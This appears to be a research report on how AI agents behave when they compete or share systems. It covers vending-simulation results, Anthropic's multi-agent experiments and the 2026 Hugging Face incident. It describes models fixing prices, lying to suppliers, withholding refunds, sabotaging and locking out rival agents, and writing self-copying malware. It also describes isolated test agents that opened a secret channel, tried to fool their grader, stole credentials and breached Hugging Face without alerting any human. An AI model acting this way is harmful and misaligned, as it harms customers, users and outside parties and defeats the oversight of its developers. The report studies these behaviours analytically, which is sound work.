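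Early in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement, which it thought could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". An agent's stated principles are therefore a poor guide to what it will do thousands of messages later, when compaction may have removed the statement from its memory.

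Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's refusals depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

Despite its misconduct, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test at every level of reasoning effort, and finished last in the Arena.

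### Price floors agreed and broken

In the July 2026 Arena round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which vending machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

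Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between the machines. It also invented quotes from suppliers' competitors and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

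The broken truces harmed the agents that had relied on them, but they probably helped customers. In the water example, cheating on the $3 agreement starts a price war that lowers the price to $1.10. If Opus 5 had been more trustworthy, its rivals would have benefited, but customers would probably have paid more for drinks.

Press accounts disagree about who won the Arena. Vending Times puts Opus 5 first with an average of $11,182, but the Andon Labs leaderboard lists that figure ($11,181.87 before rounding) as Opus 5's average in the solo test, not the Arena. TechFeed gives Arena balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. By these second-hand figures, GPT-5.6 Sol won narrowly, but a lead of $400 over six runs is not good evidence that it was the better competitor. Even in the solo test, the two models' averages have margins of about $1,300 and $2,100.

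TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just presented Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model may deceive rarely across a broad set of audits but often when it has a profit target and can profit by misleading the parties it deals with.

### Does misconduct pay?

The solo averages of successive Claude models seem to suggest that it does. The table's last column covers conduct in both the solo test and the Arena.

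| Model | Solo average | Reported misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about $8,000 | Deception, withheld refunds, price-fixing |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deception, withheld refunds, price-fixing |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 at Max, $5,787 at High | Price-fixing, less often |
| Fable 5 | less than Opus 4.7 | Deception, price-fixing |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Deception, withheld refunds, price-fixing |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Deception |

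The best-behaved model earned the least, and the two highest earners behaved badly. But we can't conclude that misconduct caused the profit from a handful of models that come from one developer and differ in many other ways. Opus 4.8 had the memory problem, and Fable 5 misbehaved and still got mediocre results.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest counterexample. In an Arena round before Opus 4.8's release, it made more money than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, though it joined price cartels. In the June round, it turned down every cartel and still finished ahead of Fable 5. A capable agent could therefore do well against deceptive rivals without copying them.

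The newest results are less encouraging. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs of each model and four Arena games among the three. None of the models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

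GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530 in the Arena, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three cheated their suppliers, so dishonesty alone can't explain GPT-6 Sol's lead. As customers would want, the agents competed rather than forming cartels, but their treatment of suppliers shows that good conduct towards one group doesn't guarantee good conduct towards another.

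Researchers could measure how much lying earns by running one model many times with and without an instruction to deal honestly. Sajja, Zimmermann and their co-authors made a similar comparison with their catering contracts and found that the more compliant agents earned less. A vending test would need to separate the income lost by telling the truth from the income lost by trusting cheats, because better training could recover the second without making the model less honest.

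### Agents that know it is a simulation

Some models recognised that no real person would suffer. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A person who bluffs at poker may still pay their bills reliably, and a model that treats the vending business as a game might likewise behave better when running a real business.

But awareness of a test can also improve behaviour. In one run, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it considered whether rivals might report it through a tool for flagging unfair behaviour, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and went ahead. Andon Labs contrasts this concern about punishment with the reasoning of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion".

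If Opus 4.8 shows restraint because it is concerned about punishment, it may behave worse when it expects nobody to check. But its written reasons are only indirect evidence of this, and a rule-abiding agent can be useful even if its motives are selfish.

Tests in the system card show that such awareness is common but don't establish in which direction it changes behaviour. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished fully simulated audit sessions from real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it could distinguish real work from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks 79% of the time. The model's behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal representations of being tested. This is some reassurance about the alignment tests in which Anthropic tried it, but in none of them was the model told to maximise profit over a simulated year while able to cheat suppliers and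 customers.

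## Agents sharing systems and markets: sabotage, collusion and the incidents of 2026

The agents in Vending-Bench could undercut or mislead each other, but each kept control of its own vending machine. Agents that share a computer system can also undo each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with agents that share a server, a job queue or a market.

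### Three agents on one server

Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. It designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

Agents built on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged everyone else's. They repeatedly shut down rival programs, disabled accounts, disguised their code as another agent's, and wrote some malware that copied itself.

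None of this requires a competitive objective. An agent whose only objective is to finish its own job (w = 0) gains by removing whatever keeps overwriting its work. Similarly, Leibo and colleagues' selfish agents learned to fire at each other when apples were scarce.

Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often apologised in writing, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in.

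The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at tasks doesn't determine how considerate it is towards other agents, and that a more capable model can use force sooner. On a real server, even a brief lockout could interrupt a service people were using.

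Each run also used copies of a single model, which probably made a truce easier to reach because copies reason alike. A Mythos 5 agent that stood down when facing an Opus 4.6 agent might lose, but the experiment didn't pit different models against each other.

Agents can also avoid conflict by working mostly on their own. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and completed most of their changes, although the games were bad with every model.

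### A contest that one side designed

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to test the three versions of the program and keep the one that performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents handed over the code.

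Suppose each user gets 1 if the program ends up in the language they asked for and 0 otherwise, and endless sabotage gives everyone 0. The contest then gives the Rust user 1 and the others 0, which is a Pareto improvement on fighting. Drawing lots would have produced the same total but given each user an equal chance. The Rust agent picked the rule that suited its side, as owners tend to do when they choose between fairness rules.

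The losing agents conceded gracefully, but what they gave up belonged to their users. A team might want its program in Go because its programmers know Go, which a speed test doesn't measure. Stopping to ask a human would also have ended the fight while leaving the decision to the people it affected, and a user may well prefer an agent that does this to one that concedes.

### A queue that everyone flooded

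Agents can also ruin a shared system without attacking anyone. Anthropic had a group of agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This is a social dilemma. An agent that asks more often than the others gets ahead of them, but if they all do it, hardly any job gets through. The damage is more sudden when the agents are copies of the same model, because copies tend to adopt the same trick at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected together, even though they could talk to each other.

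Similarity could in principle have helped them. If an agent is certain that its partner will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better for both. Acting alike leads to cooperation only if agents consider their similarity when they choose.

### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they colluded. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices.

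To see who pays for such an agreement, suppose four sellers buy a product at $10 a unit. Buyers would take 200 units if the product were free, and take 10 fewer for every dollar of the price. Their gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

| | Price war at $11 | Agreed price of $15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| Profit of each seller | $22.50 | $62.50 | +$40 |
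| Profit of all four sellers | $90 | $250 | +$160 |
| Buyers' gain | $405 | $125 | −$280 |
| Sellers and buyers together | $495 | $375 | −$120 |

The sellers' welfare almost triples, but the combined welfare of sellers and buyers falls by about a quarter because 40 units that buyers wanted at $11 go unsold.

A selfish seller has enough reason to join the cartel, since it gains $40. The buyers lose seven times that amount, so the seller would refuse if it gave each dollar they lost more than 1/7 the weight of a dollar of its own. If it also valued the other sellers' profits as much as its own, it would count a gain of $160 and refuse only if its weight on buyers were above 4/7. Concern for fellow sellers therefore quadruples the weight on buyers needed to prevent the cartel.

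As in the bottled-water example, a seller that undercuts the agreed price takes nearly all the profit, here $250, for one round. If a price war then wipes out all profit, four selfish sellers will keep to the agreement only if the chance of another round is at least three-quarters, and eight sellers only if it is at least seven-eighths. Anthropic doesn't say how long its agents' agreements lasted or how many times it ran the experiment, so the experiment shows how readily these agents collude but not how stable their collusion is.

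When Anthropic removed the private channel, the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in a price war also end up charging the same, close to cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far above the wholesale price the sellers settled, which would help distinguish the two. If the prices did stay high, a ban on private messages between sellers' agents would not protect buyers.

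### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the models had reduced safeguards. Some of the agents found they could leave messages for each other in a software library they all used.

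Staff from METR, an independent research organisation, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

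No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. As METR understands it, though, OpenAI didn't check the records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

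METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give several.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

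These classifications, which METR's staff had no time to check carefully, suggest that most agents joined at least partly to advance their own tasks. Agents that optimised only for their task could have done the same if that task was impossible.

Pure optimisers would not share so freely. A general way to fool the grader would have helped every agent with an impossible task, including those that did nothing to find it, much as the pot in a public-goods game benefits players who contribute nothing. But METR noticed no free-riding on the message board. Agents usually posted their discoveries even when this did nothing for their own task, and many took on work for the group without asking whether it would help them.

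Other agents' behaviour also served as an excuse. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. That rate does not apply to OpenAI agents in general. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched, and Will Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to influence.

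A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have emailed a researcher to ask for access to private data, but it consulted the board first and dropped the idea when a peer objected that this would be social engineering. In its search, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

### Agents that gave up their own task

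Besides sharing information, some agents ran experiments that put their own success at risk. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't observe what the grader did next, but it could leave behind a program that reported to the board. Doing so risked spoiling its submission. Other experiments could crash an agent's run or destroy its only chance of completing the task. METR calls these self-risking experiments and found that much of the group's progress depended on them.

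Some agents recruited volunteers, often from among those with little of their computing budget left. One agent with a very large budget hesitated because an early end to its run, though helpful to the team, "forfeits our chance". Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it had seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have.

Given that reasoning, an agent could make the sacrifice even if w, the weight it places on other agents' chances of passing, were small. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent gives up 0.05 of an expected pass, and the others gain 2 between them. The experiment is worthwhile for any agent with w above 0.025, though a pure optimiser would refuse.

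Agents could decide differently when the risk to their own task seemed larger. The agent that first thought of leaving a reporting program behind prepared an ambitious version, estimated that the program might ruin its submission, and deleted it minutes before finishing.

Some volunteers may have been obedient rather than altruistic. One had promised to run an experiment on the grounds that "We should obey collective", then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent insisted that it keep its promise because the result would save "hundreds". The first agent decided to run the experiment, though METR isn't certain that it did. An agent that follows orders could have w = 0 and still act like an altruist.

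i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) brought these cases to a wider audience in November, three months after METR published them. It reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, who stresses that they are only hypotheses. Models trained to be agreeable may give in to persistent pressure. They may have picked up ideals of solidarity from human writing. Or their developers may have trained them in groups that shared a reward.

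These explanations predict different behaviour. An agreeable agent should yield to anyone who presses it hard enough, including a hostile stranger. An agent that has learned to value its team's reward should make sacrifices for team-mates without being pressed, but not for outsiders. To test which explanation fits, researchers could send agents the same costly request from a team-mate, a stranger and a rival, with and without repeated urging.

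### Did training teach agents to defer to each other?

Anderson reports that OpenAI blames part of the agents' deference on subagent training. A subagent does part of a job assigned by another agent, the orchestrator. An agent rewarded in training for doing what another agent asks might treat a message from an unknown agent as an order.

OpenAI's technical report makes a narrower claim about communication. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channel during training, which then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with the tool, where collaborating is beneficial. That would help explain why agents thought of leaving messages for each other, but not why one would end its own run because another asked it to.

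OpenAI's evidence comes from reviewing past training. In one training run behind the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. Over the same training, agents also became more likely to probe their surroundings for unintended tools, and sometimes earned rewards for it. A review like this can show that a behaviour became more common during training, but not how much of the increase came from the collaboration tool.

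A researcher gave METR a similar explanation, saying that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but looking into this was outside the scope of METR's investigation. METR's findings only partly fit the explanation. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent, so there was a chain of command. But only a quarter of the agents that joined in the busiest hour gave an assignment as a reason, and some agents refused or vetoed requests.

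Agents from other developers have shown related behaviour. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories across runs that were meant to be separate. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training and that confirming this would help establish the cause. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes an April study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which agents, without being told to, used various tactics to keep other bots from being deleted, even when this conflicted with their assigned task. Agents may therefore have a general tendency to side with other agents, not just a habit of obeying orchestrators.

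So the claim about deference is plausible but unproven. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, only one of them as a subagent, and count how often each abandons its task when a peer asks it to.

In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. This suggests that an agent's behaviour depends a good deal on the conditions under which it works, as well as on its training, although the tests measured break-ins rather than deference.

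### Cooperative towards whom?

The agents on the message board behaved well by the standards of most games in earlier sections. They shared what they knew, kept many of their promises, rarely if ever free-rode, and sometimes bore costs for the group. They also invented rules for managing common resources, including one that let any agent object before another changed something important. One agent that wanted to take over a missing colleague's job looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and waited for objections.

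This cooperation was bad for those outside it. OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do alone, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, both this cooperation and the sellers' price agreement were collusion.

| Case | Who the agents cooperated with | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing game | Rival sellers | Buyers |
| Contest over the program | The other two agents | Users whose language lost |
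| Attack on Hugging Face | Other agents in the test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

A single weight w can't describe these agents. It works for two players, but each of these cases involves at least three kinds of party: other agents, the people the agent works for, and outsiders. An agent can give other agents a high weight and the rest almost none.

The agents on the board gave outsiders some weight. The group that broke into Hugging Face refused to trick one of its researchers' counterparts by email, and one agent decided not to restart or delete the company's servers because of the "huge ethical risks", though it kept using stolen credentials. These limits did little to stop the attack, whereas the wish to help peers affected what hundreds of agents did.

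Researchers could measure how much weight agents give to outsiders by adding a party that can't speak or retaliate to a game, then checking whether the agents still cooperate at its expense.

### What each kind of training rewards

Developers have commercial reasons to train agents to work together. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 cooperating Mythos Preview agents found 266 weaknesses in open-source software, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The cooperating agents processed about four times as much text and could search more of the code. On the parts that both groups searched, they were about equally efficient. But the two groups found mostly different weaknesses, so a company would benefit from using both approaches.

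Anderson argues that each way of training agents in groups brings its own hazard. In a small example of the incentives, two agents look for faults in software, and each can share a tool with its partner, sabotage its partner's work, or join its partner in deceiving the grader. The table shows how each act changes an agent's reward if the developer bases that reward on the team's total, the agent's own result, or the agent's lead over its partner.

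| Act | Team's total | Own result | Lead over partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a tool (costs 1, gives partner 3) | +2 | −1 | −4 |
| Sabotage partner (costs 1, takes 3 from partner) | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| Deceive the grader together (each gains 2) | +4 | +2 | 0 |

Rewarding agents for their team's total encourages sharing, but of the three schemes it also rewards joint deception most. An agent rewarded for its lead over the others loses that incentive to deceive jointly but gains one to sabotage them. None of the three schemes penalizes harm to whoever relies on the grader.

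Anderson expects fully cooperative training to make agents defer too readily to a group, collude, and develop terse ways of communicating that people can't follow. The main evidence is the Hugging Face incident, which shows that a group of agents can collude on a large scale, but the link to cooperative training depends on OpenAI's review of its own runs. METR found that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. It suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with related tasks. Those conditions would hold however their developer had trained them.

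Relative-performance training rewards each agent according to how much it seems to have contributed. Anderson expects free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to hide useful work from colleagues. He offers no incident in which this happened, so for now the prediction rests on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is sound within its limits, because an agent's reward falls when a partner's success makes the agent's own contribution look smaller.

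Anderson uses "competitive training" to mean placing agents among rivals and rewarding them for something like making money. This report calls such an agent a pure optimiser, since a rival's loss earns it nothing in itself. Anderson expects this training to lead to conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. This hazard has the best support, which comes from the business training that Anthropic removed before releasing Opus 4.8. Anderson overstates the case when he writes that the bad behaviour disappeared after the removal, because Andon Labs still caught Opus 4.8 fixing prices.

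He also cites the fight over the server as a warning that more aggressive reinforcement learning could make agents overeager and cause conflict even in cooperative settings. The results don't show conflict steadily worsening across models. The older models were the worst at settling, and Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. But the danger remains, since the Mythos models sometimes used force before they made peace.

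Training against one hazard can make another worse. Anderson warns that agents that learn to resist exploitation may hold more firmly to their goals and become harder for people to correct. Teaching agents to trust each other less has a similar drawback. Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. Groups running on most models chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents in this test needed to take a lone dissenter more seriously. But they needed to be more suspicious in a separate test, where one of four informants regularly lied, so no single level of trust would be right for both.

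Developers can't avoid the problem by training each agent alone, either. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that a system trained to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to become cooperative, however capable it is. Once people deploy such a system, others react to it, and the world no longer matches the one it learned from. The agents on Anthropic's server had a simple version of this problem. Each took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and responded with countermeasures, which gave the others good reason to think it was obstructing them.
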